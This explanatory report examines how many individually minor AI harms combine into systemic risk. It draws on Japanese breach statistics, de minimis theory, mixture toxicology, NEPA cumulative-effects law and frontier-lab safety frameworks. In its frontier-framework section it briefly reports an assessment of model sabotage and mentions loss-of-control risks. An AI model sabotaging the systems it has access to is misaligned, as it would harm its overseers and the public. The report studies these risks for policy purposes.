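# Combining many individually minor AI harms into an estimate of systemic risk

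## What it means to combine small AI harms into one estimate

Risk aggregation means combining the risks from many sources into one estimate for a whole, such as a company, an industry or a country. Insurers and bank supervisors do it routinely. Assessors of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly consider one danger at a time, such as a cyberattack, a fraud or a piece of bad medical advice. They estimate how likely and how severe it is, and set it aside if the risk is small. AI now contributes to many of these small harms, and assessing each one separately does not show how much damage they could do together.

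A run of cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 shows why the question is hard. As late as 22 September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had issued security patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), a post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The post concerned "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents probe a target largely by themselves. Security teams developed these tools to test their own defences, but attackers now pair them with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers.

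The agency wrote that "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Compared with human attackers who lack them, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that attackers could now exploit, at great scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). The NCSC's newer post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), puts more weight on the progress of the most advanced models, so its earlier statement that the weaknesses were not new describes the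 autumn's attacks and may not apply to later ones.

Businesses in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (個人情報保護委員会). The official counts below come from its summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The columns on the right group the reports by the number of people affected.

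| Month (2026) | Reports | Up to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | 1 to 10 million | Over 10 million | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 151 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 149 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 162 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 197 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 205 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 229 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 588 | 23 | 18 | 4 | 197 |

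The daily rate rose from about 10 reports in September to about 52 in the first half of October. The total of 2,094 compares with 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). How much of the rise is due to AI remains uncertain. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the breaches to AI tools but doesn't give the proportion. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office judged it likely that attackers were using AI. A newspaper account of its warning, 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い* (2026), adds that they may be chaining together weaknesses that are each rated low-risk.

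Four in five of the reports concerned 100,000 people or fewer, and a national risk assessor would have little reason to study any one of them. But the 41 reports that each concerned more than a million people together account for at least 95 million of the roughly 260 million person-records in the Commission's total. October's largest leak, at the image-sharing service Gyazo, involved about 23.6 million records, according to *今日もどこかで情報漏えい* (東郷, 2026), a column on Japanese data leaks. That equals about 236 leaks of 100,000 records each.

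Neither headline total is quite what it seems. The 260 million is about twice Japan's population, because many people appear in several leaks. The 2,094 leaves out banks and telecom companies, which report through other ministries, and it may contain the same event twice, since the Commission receives reports from both a contractor and the client whose data the contractor held. Shared suppliers can stretch that problem a long way. An attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service that companies use to handle customer information, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If every one of them filed a report, that single attack would produce more entries than the regulator had received in the previous half-year. (Jiji Press did not report whether the KARTE attackers used AI.)

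Suppose a government asks its risk assessor how worried to be about the whole run of breaches. The answer can be "very" even though most of the breaches are minor, the weaknesses are familiar and the remedies are well known. Reporting law gives the assessor little help. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found no mechanism for aggregating related incidents that individually fall below a reporting threshold. Gomez and colleagues had identified the same gap when they compared California's law on advanced AI with the EU's.

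### The terms of the calculation

A *stressor* is an AI-enabled source of harm or strain that an assessor treats as a single item. AI-assisted breaches of customer databases could be one stressor and voice-cloning fraud another. *Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as defined in Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act.

*Expected loss* is the average loss over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a firm has a 2% chance in a year of a breach that costs $2 million, and otherwise loses nothing, its expected loss for that year is $40,000. This figure is useful for budgets and insurance premiums, but it doesn't show how much losses can vary, since the firm will lose either nothing or $2 million in any given year. *Tail risk* is the probability of a total loss far above the average.

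*Coping capacity* is the number or size of simultaneous harms that institutions can absorb and repair. Because this capacity is limited, the timing of harms matters. A response team that can handle three breaches at once can easily manage twelve spread over a year, but if all twelve happen in one week, nine victims have to wait, even if each attack does the same initial damage.

### Systemic risk in finance and in the AI Act

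The term "systemic risk" came into AI policy from finance, and its meaning changed in the process. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the financial concept through studies of the 1930s bank runs and the rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Kaufman and Scott's definition, one of the most cited, is the probability of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Schwarcz later added a mechanism to the definition, in which an event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. The EU's 2010 regulation on financial oversight refers to a disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Under each of these definitions, an assessor has to examine the whole system, because the condition of one bank is not enough to determine systemic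 risk.

Article 3(65) of the AI Act starts from the AI model instead. It sets three conditions:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society at large.
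- It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, that is, into the products and services that other firms build on the model.

The conditions do not include the breakdown of a whole system. The Act's recitals mention a chain reaction that could affect an entire city or field of activity, but only as one example in a long list that also includes bias and disinformation.

The specificity condition causes the most trouble for anyone who wants to add up small harms. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of it and conclude that one prevails, though it is not the one they prefer. On that reading, a risk is systemic only if it is much greater in the most advanced models than in older ones, so a risk that is high in both does not count. In the autumn's cyberattacks, a fair test of this reading, attackers used cheap open models, and the NCSC judged that their tools gave them no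 capability that a typical attacker lacked. On that evidence, much of the harm could fall outside Article 3(65) however large the total grew, though the part that came through resold access to stronger models might be covered.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic risks" in another sense, which includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. It covers cyberattacks and fraud in a separate chapter on malicious use, so the Japanese breaches would not count as systemic under its classification.

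The financial sense of systemic risk is the useful one for aggregation, once it is extended to other systems such as public health or a society. It then means the risk that a whole system stops working properly, as distinct from harm to its separate parts. By this definition, 2,094 breach reports are not in themselves a systemic event, but they would become one if, for example, the breaches left hospitals unable to admit patients or made people stop trusting online payment.

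The AI literature gives a reason to look for gradual failure as well as sudden collapse. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 papers and concluded that systemic risks from AI rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. The review catalogues what researchers have written and does not test whether the risks are plausible, so it is evidence of expert concern more than of frequency. It also includes harms with no obvious individual victim, such as a general loss of trust as fake content spreads. Hacker and colleagues argue that a collective harm can exceed the sum of the individual ones. An assessor who only adds up victims' losses would miss both this excess and the harms with no obvious victim.

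### Three things "the total" can mean

Someone who asks for the total risk may want the average loss, the probability that losses will exceed some limit, or the probability of one named catastrophe. These are different quantities, and a change that lowers one can raise another. Two invented countries show how:

| | Average loss per year | Probability of losing over $50 million | Probability of a week-long payments outage |
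|---|---|---|---|
| Country A: 10,000 frauds of $1,000 each, every year | $10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Country B: a 1% chance each year of one $500 million loss, which one time in ten is a payments outage | $5 million | 1% | 0.1% |

Country A is twice as risky as Country B when risk is measured by average loss. But if either country's institutions can absorb at most $50 million in losses a year, Country A never reaches that limit, while Country B exceeds it once a century on average. If engineers in Country B made the payments outage impossible and changed nothing else, its probability would fall from 0.1% to zero. The probability of losing more than $50 million would fall only from 1% to 0.9%, because nine-tenths of the ways to lose that much would remain.

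Much of the disagreement about small AI harms is about which of these numbers matters. A ministry that compensates fraud victims needs the average. A regulator who has to keep hospitals running needs the probability of exceeding a limit. The natural limit is coping capacity, which may be measured in simultaneous incidents rather than money. Analysts of extreme risk usually ask about a specific catastrophe, including the hypothesis that accumulated AI harms could lead to human extinction. An analyst who concludes that the autumn's breaches made no such catastrophe more likely may well be right, but that conclusion doesn't give the ministry or the regulator the number they need.

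### Four routes from small to large

Small harms can become a large one when they add up, share a cause, weaken the capacity to cope, or cascade. A single episode may involve several of these.

Harms can simply be added together even if they are unconnected. For example, when criminals use AI to write scam messages, each victim loses a modest amount, and the national loss is the total of those amounts. Bengio and colleagues describe such fraud as well documented, though systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited.

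When stressors share a cause, one fault makes many of them occur at once. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias. Firms build hiring, lending and content-moderation tools on the same model, so the same error appears in all of them. A similar example in finance is trading programs that learned from similar data and sell at the same moment.

Harms can also use up the resources needed to deal with other harms. On 2 November 2026, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) announced in *不正アクセスによる個人情報漏えい等の被害にあわれた方の相談受付強化について* (2026) that it was strengthening its public help desk because of the run of breaches. The same desk advises people who have encountered a computer virus or a phishing message, so the time its staff spend on leaked passwords leaves less time for those callers.

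In a cascade, one failure triggers the next. For example, an intruder's AI agent finds a forgotten access key at a software supplier, a search that the NCSC says can now take minutes. The intruder uses the key to enter a payroll company that runs the supplier's software. The company shuts down its systems, and its clients' employees go unpaid.

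## Why risks that are negligible one by one can matter together

Standard practice drops many small harms at the start of an assessment, so the assessor can't add them up later. Under the *de minimis* principle, an assessor may ignore any risk that falls below a *screening threshold*, a set level of probability or severity. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) distinguishes two versions. In the version it takes from Peterson, a risk is negligible if its probability is below the threshold, however bad the outcome would be. In Fiksel's version, a risk is negligible if its expected loss is below the threshold. Much of the debate concerns a threshold of one in a million for lifetime probability.

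Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because the medicine is worth it has weighed that risk. Analysts drop a de minimis risk before weighing it, so they never add it to a total.

There are good reasons for having a threshold. Nobody has time to study every risk. Estimates of very small probabilities are also noisy. If an estimate of one in a million could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a ranking of such risks mostly reflects errors in the estimates. Finally, Mumpower pointed out that if tiny probabilities are sufficiently more expensive to eliminate than larger ones, a simple threshold can lead to the same decision as a full cost-benefit analysis.

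Deciding where to set the threshold is harder. One proposal is to ignore any risk whose effects scientists could not detect afterwards. Lundgren and Stefánsson repeat a counterexample from Hansson, in which three substances each add half a percentage point to the probability of death, or five deaths per 1,000 people exposed. With the first substance, almost nobody would have died otherwise, so doctors can identify the five victims. With the second, ten would have died anyway, and statisticians can tell that about five of the 15 deaths are extra, but not which five. With the third, 100 would have died anyway, and the extra five cannot be distinguished from random variation. All three substances do the same harm, but an assessor who followed the proposal would ignore the third. AI-assisted fraud resembles that case wherever ordinary fraud is already common, so the assessor would ignore it too.

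### Dividing a risk until it disappears

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main objection is that the verdict depends on how someone divides up the risks. The argument runs as follows:

1. A sensible threshold depends on how many people face the risk. A one-in-10,000 chance of death may look negligible in a community of 100 people, where it means an expected 0.01 deaths. In a population of a million, it means 100 deaths.
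2. The same risk can therefore fall below the threshold for every small group and above it for all the groups together.
3. If each group applies the threshold separately, every group may accept the risk, even when it is almost certain that someone in the whole population will die. A certain death is not negligible.
4. If one assessor applies the threshold to the whole population over time, that assessor must also take account of other risks, including those from products that nobody has introduced yet. No one with limited time and information can do this.
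5. So the threshold either gives the wrong answer or is unusable.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose a new product would expose each of a country's 10 million people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, and each of the country's 1,000 towns of 10,000 people decides whether to allow it. In one town, the probability of at least one death is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. Every town council could reasonably call that negligible, but if they all allow the product, the expected number of deaths across the country is ten.

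| Independent risks of one in a million | Expected number that occur | Probability of at least one | Probability of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.95% |

The last column limits what this arithmetic can prove. With 10,000 independent risks, there is a 1% chance that something happens but only a one-in-20,000 chance that two things do. Rare, unconnected events seldom coincide, so sheer number does little to overwhelm institutions until the expected count gets close to their capacity. (If the risks share a cause, the expected number stays the same and the last column can change a great deal.)

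Thresholds for expected loss have the same weakness. In the invented Country A, which has 10,000 frauds of $1,000 each a year, a threshold of $5,000 would exclude every fraud, and therefore the entire $10 million annual loss, from the analysis.

Lundgren and Stefánsson add a separate objection to ignoring small risks completely. Suppose a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical, except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the committee ignores that risk, it must rank the paints equally, even though one is worse in some circumstances and better in none. Likewise, ignoring all risks below a threshold would lead people to pass up safety measures that cost nothing. The objection is hard to answer, but it applies only when small risks are ignored completely, so a committee that used them to break ties would avoid it.

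### Small effects on many people

The philosopher Derek Parfit criticized ignoring small quantities in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to ignore tiny chances when the stakes are very high or when the chance is taken very many times. In Parfit's example, nuclear engineers ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Under that rule, each component of a reactor could have a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors of 1,000 components each, the operators would run that risk a million times every ten days.

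Parfit applies the same reasoning to effects that are certain but very small. A thousand wounded, thirsty men lie in a desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. If everyone contributes, every man gets a full pint, but anyone who thinks that unnoticeable benefits don't count must conclude that nobody has a reason to contribute. In the harmful version, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an unnoticeable amount, and the victims end up in agony.

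Parfit argues that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. An opponent can deny this, but Parfit answers that a thousand such steps together then couldn't make the pain worse either, which is absurd. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such effects but found Parfit's three main arguments "highly questionable", including his claim about unnoticeable changes in pain. This dispute doesn't matter for many AI harms, because someone who loses $1,000 to a scam will notice. It matters more for harms such as slightly worse advice to millions of people, where each person may be unable to tell that anything has changed.

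In these cases, an assessor can either add up one act's tiny effects on everyone it touches or look at the combined effects of a group of acts. Parfit first thought that some cases required the group method, but he withdrew this in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". On his later view, it is enough to ask what difference each act can be expected to make, given what other people are likely to do. For an AI developer, that difference is the harm a product adds to a world that already contains its competitors.

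The difference an act makes can also be smaller than its apparent share. In another of Parfit's cases, the water cart is already full, so an extra pint runs down the drain. Some of Japan's data leaks may also have added little harm, since many people appear in several of them and a criminal who already has someone's address gains little from a second copy. Counting each leak as if it were the only one would overstate the total harm.

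### The case for keeping a threshold

Defenders of thresholds can concede much of this and still use them. In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) argue that critics have mostly treated risk as probability alone. They also consider approaches that count uncertainty, and the knowledge behind an estimate, as part of the risk. In their view, the principle remains a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). One practical attraction of these approaches is that an assessor could refuse to dismiss a risk when the low estimate is only a guess.

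But better knowledge of one risk doesn't reveal how many others there are. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued in 2020 that the problem of dividing up risks returns at every level of certainty that has its own threshold. Martin Smith instead proposed basing the threshold on how abnormal an event would be, rather than how improbable it is. Lundgren and Stefánsson reject that version too in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023).

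A threshold can be a sensible way to decide which risks to study in detail, provided that the assessor derives it from a tolerable total risk and keeps count of the risks it excludes. The probability that at least one of many risks occurs is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not they are independent. So if a regulator will tolerate a 1% chance of at least one death and expects 10,000 similar risks, a threshold of one in a million for each keeps the total within that limit. If there are a million such risks, the threshold has to fall to one in 100 million.

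This method still requires an estimate of the number of risks, and Lundgren and Stefánsson say an ordinary assessor can't know that number. But their argument shows only that a perfect count is impossible. An assessor who doesn't know whether there are 10,000 or 30,000 similar risks can still put the upper limit on their combined risk at between 1% and 3%, which is usable and much better than leaving them all out.

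### Evidence from chemical mixtures

Toxicologists have tested whether exposures that seem harmless separately can have an effect together. In *Something from "nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) combined eight chemicals that weakly imitate estrogen, including bisphenol A, which is used in plastics, and genistein, which occurs in soya. They measured the response in yeast cells genetically modified to react to estrogens. Each chemical was present well below its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest level at which a test finds no effect, and below the concentration that produces 1% of the maximum effect. The researchers set the proportions by potency so that no single chemical could account for most of the result.

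The mixture had a substantial effect. "Nothing" is in quotation marks in the title because "no observed effect" means that a test could not detect an effect, and eight effects too small to detect individually can together produce a detectable one. The size of the effect was more informative than the fact that there was one, because the researchers had predicted the size by four methods.

*Independent action* assumes that the chemicals work through separate mechanisms. As in the calculation for the towns, separate effects e₁, e₂ and so on give a joint effect of 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…. *Effect summation* adds the separate effects.

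*Concentration addition* assumes that the chemicals behave like stronger or weaker dilutions of one substance, so it adds doses before calculating the effect. A mixture reaches a given effect when c₁/C₁ + c₂/C₂ + … = 1, where each c is a chemical's concentration in the mixture and each C is the concentration at which that chemical alone would produce that effect. Assessors apply the same idea when they use *toxicity equivalency factors* to convert every chemical into an equivalent amount of a reference chemical.

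Concentration addition and the equivalency factors predicted the results very well, while independent action and effect summation clearly underestimated them. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a dose d has an effect of d²/(1 + d²), so that a dose of 1 produces half the maximum effect. Eight chemicals are each present at a dose of 0.05, which alone would have an effect of about 0.25%. Effect summation and independent action both predict an effect of about 2% for the mixture. Concentration addition gives a total dose of 0.4 and an effect of about 14%. The predictions differ because the dose-response curve gets steeper as the dose rises from zero, so each chemical does more damage alongside the others than it would alone. If the curve were a straight line, adding doses and adding effects would give the same answer.

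This is good evidence that adding up separate effects can give a badly wrong total even when every measurement is right. But it comes from yeast, and the researchers chose the chemicals because they act in the same way. A project for the UK's Food Standards Agency tested more than 50 mixtures of up to 31 hormone-disrupting chemicals, but it too aimed mainly to find general principles rather than to estimate the danger to people.

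Regulators need something simpler than a full dose-response curve for every chemical. The *hazard index* divides each exposure by a reference level, usually the highest exposure that a regulator considers safe, and adds the results. Suppose a person takes in 2 milligrams a day of one substance with a reference level of 5, 0.3 milligrams of a second with a reference level of 1, and 0.05 milligrams of a third with a reference level of 0.1. The index is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2. Each exposure is at or below half its reference level, but the total is above 1, which is a reason to look more closely. The index is not a probability, so 1.2 doesn't mean a 20% chance of illness. Adding the results makes most sense for substances that damage the same organ in a similar way.

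### Cumulative effects in US environmental law

Environmental regulators faced the same problem with building projects. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In 1976 the Supreme Court held in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* that an agency must consider several coal proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. Two years later the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), an advisory body in the White House, issued binding regulations.

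The CEQ's definition of cumulative effects covered the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. These effects could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". A member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, recounted this history in a separate opinion published in June 2026. The commissioner gave the example of a small increase in air pollution, which may matter a great deal in a community that industry already pollutes heavily and hardly at all somewhere else.

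Agencies often assessed cumulative impacts badly or not at all. *Cumulative impacts in environmental assessments*, a review of 89 short environmental assessments from the first half of 1992, found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and 19 covered some of the affected resources but not others. *Documentation of cumulative impacts in environmental impact statements* reviewed 33 of the longer environmental impact statements and found that they had improved since 1990 but were still inconsistent and inadequate. Smith (2006), in *Cumulative Impact Assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act*, examined 25 opinions of one federal appeals court and wrote that agencies had a "very poor track record" in such cases. Opponents probably sue over the weakest analyses, so court cases make the average look worse than it is, but the 1992 sample, which did not come from lawsuits, also showed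 poor work.

In addition to the lack of practice, the method was still not well understood conceptually in 2018, according to Blakley's review of the international literature, *Trends, Issues and Insights in Cumulative Effects Assessment*. Researchers kept calling for assessments of whole regions, since a company that wants to build one pipeline is badly placed to describe everything else that affects a river.

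The definition is no longer in force. President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind the CEQ's regulations, and the CEQ concluded that it may lack the authority to bind other agencies without that order. It removed all of the regulations in an interim rule in February 2025. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026) made the removal final on 8 January 2026. The decision was about legal authority, so the CEQ did not need to find that small effects never add up. The Department of the Interior dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026 (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, 2026).

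FERC followed on 18 June, in an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The commissioners wrote that a separate category of cumulative effects "exceeds what NEPA requires" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *FERC Determined NEPA Does Not Require a Cumulative Impacts Analysis*, 2026). The commission's chair, Laura Swett, said it would stop spending valuable staff time and applicants' money on analysis that the law doesn't require (Anchondo and Farah, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, 2026). Limited attention is also one of the main reasons for de minimis thresholds.

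Some of the duty remains, because the statute still requires agencies to study reasonably foreseeable effects. The commissioner who wrote separately argued that this requirement, together with *Kleppe*, obliges FERC to judge each project against the actual condition of its surroundings. Agencies now largely decide how much that means in practice. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that judges owe agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of an environmental impact statement (Waters, 2026, *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*). Challenges claiming that an agency left out other projects will probably be harder to win.

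### What carries over to AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI. If 10,000 firms each run a customer-service chatbot with an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a death, the chance of at least one death in a year is 1%, the same as in the invented town. A regulator who reads the firms' risk assessments one at a time will find all 10,000 acceptable. Thresholds in AI incident laws can similarly hide the combined size of harms that have already happened.

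The hazard index is much harder to transfer to AI harms. It needs a measured exposure for each stressor, a reference level to divide it by, and a reason to think that the stressors damage the same thing. Toxicologists can express every exposure in milligrams, but no comparable unit covers both a phishing campaign and a biased hiring tool, and neither has an accepted safe level.

A partial substitute is to group stressors by a resource they all use up. Suppose a public help desk, like the one Japan's IPA strengthened in November, has 400 staff hours a week. Calls about leaked passwords take 160 hours, phishing takes 140 and viruses take 180. These are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.45 of capacity, which add up to 1.2, so some callers will not get help that week. The calculation has the same form as the hazard index, with staff hours in place of milligrams. It covers only one resource, so the callers' financial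 losses and loss of trust in online services have to be counted separately.

The yeast experiment gives assessors a reason to check how AI harms combine, though it is not evidence that they combine in the same way. Damage may accelerate as harms accumulate, for example if a help desk runs out of staff, or it may level off, for example if criminals leak the same address again. The pattern could differ between systems, so an assessor would have to measure it.

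Some methods for impact assessment already exist in AI policy. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) designed a process for a Council of Europe committee. The team behind an AI project first makes a preliminary risk analysis, which serves as a screen by determining how much further assessment is proportionate. The team and the people affected then assess the project's possible effects on human rights and democracy in detail.

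The CEQ's old definition suggests that a process like this could also assess each system together with similar systems already in use, whoever runs them. For a hiring tool, this would mean estimating how many employers screen the same applicants with similar software, and how often one person can expect to be wrongly rejected across all of them. The American record suggests that requiring each project to do this separately would produce superficial assessments. A developer can describe its own hiring tool, but only a regulator or a statistics office is likely to know how many other tools have already screened the same applicants.

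## Threat assessments built on one scenario at a time

The companies that build the most advanced AI models start their risk assessments by picking a few catastrophes severe enough to justify a detailed study. They then ask whether a particular model could help cause each one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is a set of capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards.

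### From a severe outcome to a threshold

An assessment of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose a severe outcome, such as a biological attack.
2. Trace a path to it. The assessors work out what an attacker would have to do and which of those tasks are too hard for most people today.
3. Test whether the model supplies the missing steps, for example by giving a novice the help that would otherwise take an expert.
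4. Compare the result with a threshold. Below it, the developer can go ahead. Above it, the developer needs stronger safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows this pattern. Analysts identify the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, and define a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for one of those paths. Testers look for early warnings, using an alert threshold that a model should reach before the critical level. If a model reaches none of the critical levels, the company treats its risk as acceptable for further development and release, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to a severe scenario.

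That conclusion covers only the scenarios the analysts traced. A model below every level can still write scam messages or give bad medical advice. Google leaves such risks to its other safety practices.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, applied the method to four threats. Most of the analysis concerned Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Threat | Anthropic's finding | Rating |
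|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with access to important systems | Probably has no consistent dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Good at long software tasks, but far from able to do all the work | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Knows a great deal, but runs behind filters and other safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
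| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Not yet able to help teams that already have good resources | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that the risk from each threat was low and that, given this, its work passed a cost-benefit test for society. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires an overall risk assessment, but it states this requirement in one sentence and gives no method. In the February report, the overall assessment and the decision on benefits together filled at most one of roughly 100 pages.

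Inferring a low total from four low ratings is defensible, because the probability that at least one of the threats happens can't be more than four times the probability of the most likely one, however they overlap. The assessors also allowed for some interactions. Anthropic worries about sabotage largely because it could make other catastrophes more likely, and Google DeepMind gives special attention to automated AI research because it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. Assessing the listed catastrophes one at a time therefore probably misses little of the risk they pose, but the method misses more by leaving other harms off the list.

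### What stays off the list

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. The definition includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, "arising from a single incident". A hundred thousand separate frauds of $20,000 each would cost $2 billion without meeting that test. Other kinds of severe harm could also count, since the definition says "includes", but OpenAI currently assesses much the same categories as other developers, namely cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

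OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter about which capabilities it covers. A capability's dangers must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Slow damage that is in principle reversible fails the last condition, however many people it affects. OpenAI also announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

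The middle tier for cyberattacks in OpenAI's governance framework is the one place that does cover small harms. It includes models that can automate existing kinds of attack and increase their number. The autumn's attacks in Britain and Japan fit that description fairly well, but many of the attackers used cheap open models, and OpenAI tests only its own models.

Assessing each developer's models separately leaves another gap. When Google DeepMind's assessors judge the remaining risk of a model with dangerous capabilities, they may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already public, in which case one more probably adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release. But as with the 1,000 town councils, if five developers all reason this way, each finds its own contribution small even though all five models are in use.

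Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the argument that a model adds little risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that one company can't keep the risk low for the whole industry.

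### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published the final text in July 2025. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The drafters assumed it would cover about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

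The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a developer to always consider four risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons and accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other risks its model might pose. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then compares the risk with tiers it defined in advance, mainly by capability, and allows a safety margin. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the process before going ahead.

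Measure 4.1 does require a judgement on combined risk. Developers must determine whether each identified risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and justify how they decide. The phrase about overall risk occurs three times in the measure, so it is unlikely to be a slip. A developer that only assesses each risk separately has not done everything the measure requires.

But the Code gives no method for the combined judgement. The glossary doesn't define "overall", and developers set tiers for one risk at a time. Their estimates may be words such as "moderate", which can't be added up. They are also supposed to reach the overall verdict by applying their criteria to each risk, so a developer could wrongly argue that if every risk passes, the total passes too. Suppose a developer accepts a probability of up to 1% a year for each of the four risks, but no more than 2% for all of them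 together. Every risk could pass while the total came close to 4%. A summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the process as continuing until risk is acceptable "across all identified risks", which suggests how easily the overall judgement can be overlooked.

Even a careful overall judgement would cover only one developer's model, not the combined effect of all developers' models. However, the features that can make a risk systemic under the European Commission's Code include the number of people a model reaches and the potential to set off other risks or chain reactions. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could use that wording to press developers for a combined estimate.

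Another provision could let small increases in risk build up from one model to the next. A developer may skip some of the outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, and it may disregard minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk when making that comparison. Once the new model has gone through the full assessment, it can serve as the reference for the next. The capability tiers would limit the cumulative increase as long as the developer didn't move them.

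### The maximum credible accident

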